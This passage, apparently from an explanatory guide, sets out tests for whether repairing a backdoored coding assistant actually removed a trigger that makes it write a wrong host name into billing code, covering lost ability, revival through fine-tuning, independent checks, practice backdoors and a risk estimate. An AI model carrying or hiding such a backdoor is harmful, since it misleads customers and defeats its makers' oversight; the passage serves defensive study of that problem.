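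3. The assistant's abilities are intact. A low attack success rate is meaningless if the repair has ruined the model. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, ran repairs on image classifiers that nobody had poisoned. Seven methods cost them between 0.13 and 5.7 percentage points of accuracy, and an eighth destroyed 41 of 50 models. Running the same repair on a sound model of the same design shows how much damage comes from the method itself.
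4. Further training doesn't revive the redirect. The team should first train a copy on ordinary billing code with only correct host names. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) uses a similar test, in which the training text leaves out the answers, so any that return must have been in the model already. A second copy can get a few dozen examples with the trigger and the wrong host. Any model will learn the redirect from enough of these, so the team has to compare its speed with that of a sound model.
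5. An independent team gets the same results with its own prompts. It should also run its tests on the preserved altered version. If they don't reveal the redirect there, they can't show that the repair removed it.

The fourth test matters for customers as well as investigators, because many customers fine-tune the assistant on their own code and could unintentionally bring back a suppressed redirect.

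If the team never found the trigger, it can't run the first two tests. The revival test is also weaker, because the team can't write triggered examples, and training on ordinary code may bring the redirect back without anyone seeing it. The independent team can repeat only the remaining tests.

The best substitute is to test the repair method on practice backdoors. The team can plant 20 different ones in copies of the assistant, have colleagues who don't know the triggers repair the copies, and count how many backdoors survive. Even if none do, the true failure rate for backdoors of those kinds could be as high as about 14%, and the attacker may have used a different kind.

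The rates in Huang and colleagues' experiments give a rough idea of what this means for the decision. Suppose the team thinks there is a 50% chance that someone altered the assistant, and the repair fails in 5 cases out of 40, as theirs did. The chance that a working backdoor remains is then

0.5 × 5/40 ≈ 6%.

This chance is slightly above the 5% threshold for stopping the assistant in the earlier example. If customers have reproduced the wrong host name, tampering is almost certain and the chance rises to about 12%. The team can't rely on a proof instead, because methods that remove unknown backdoors with a formal guarantee don't yet cover language models.

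A maker that hasn't found the trigger should therefore go back to a sound version if it has one. Otherwise, it could repair the assistant, put a filter in front of it and keep it away from tools and critical customers while training a replacement.
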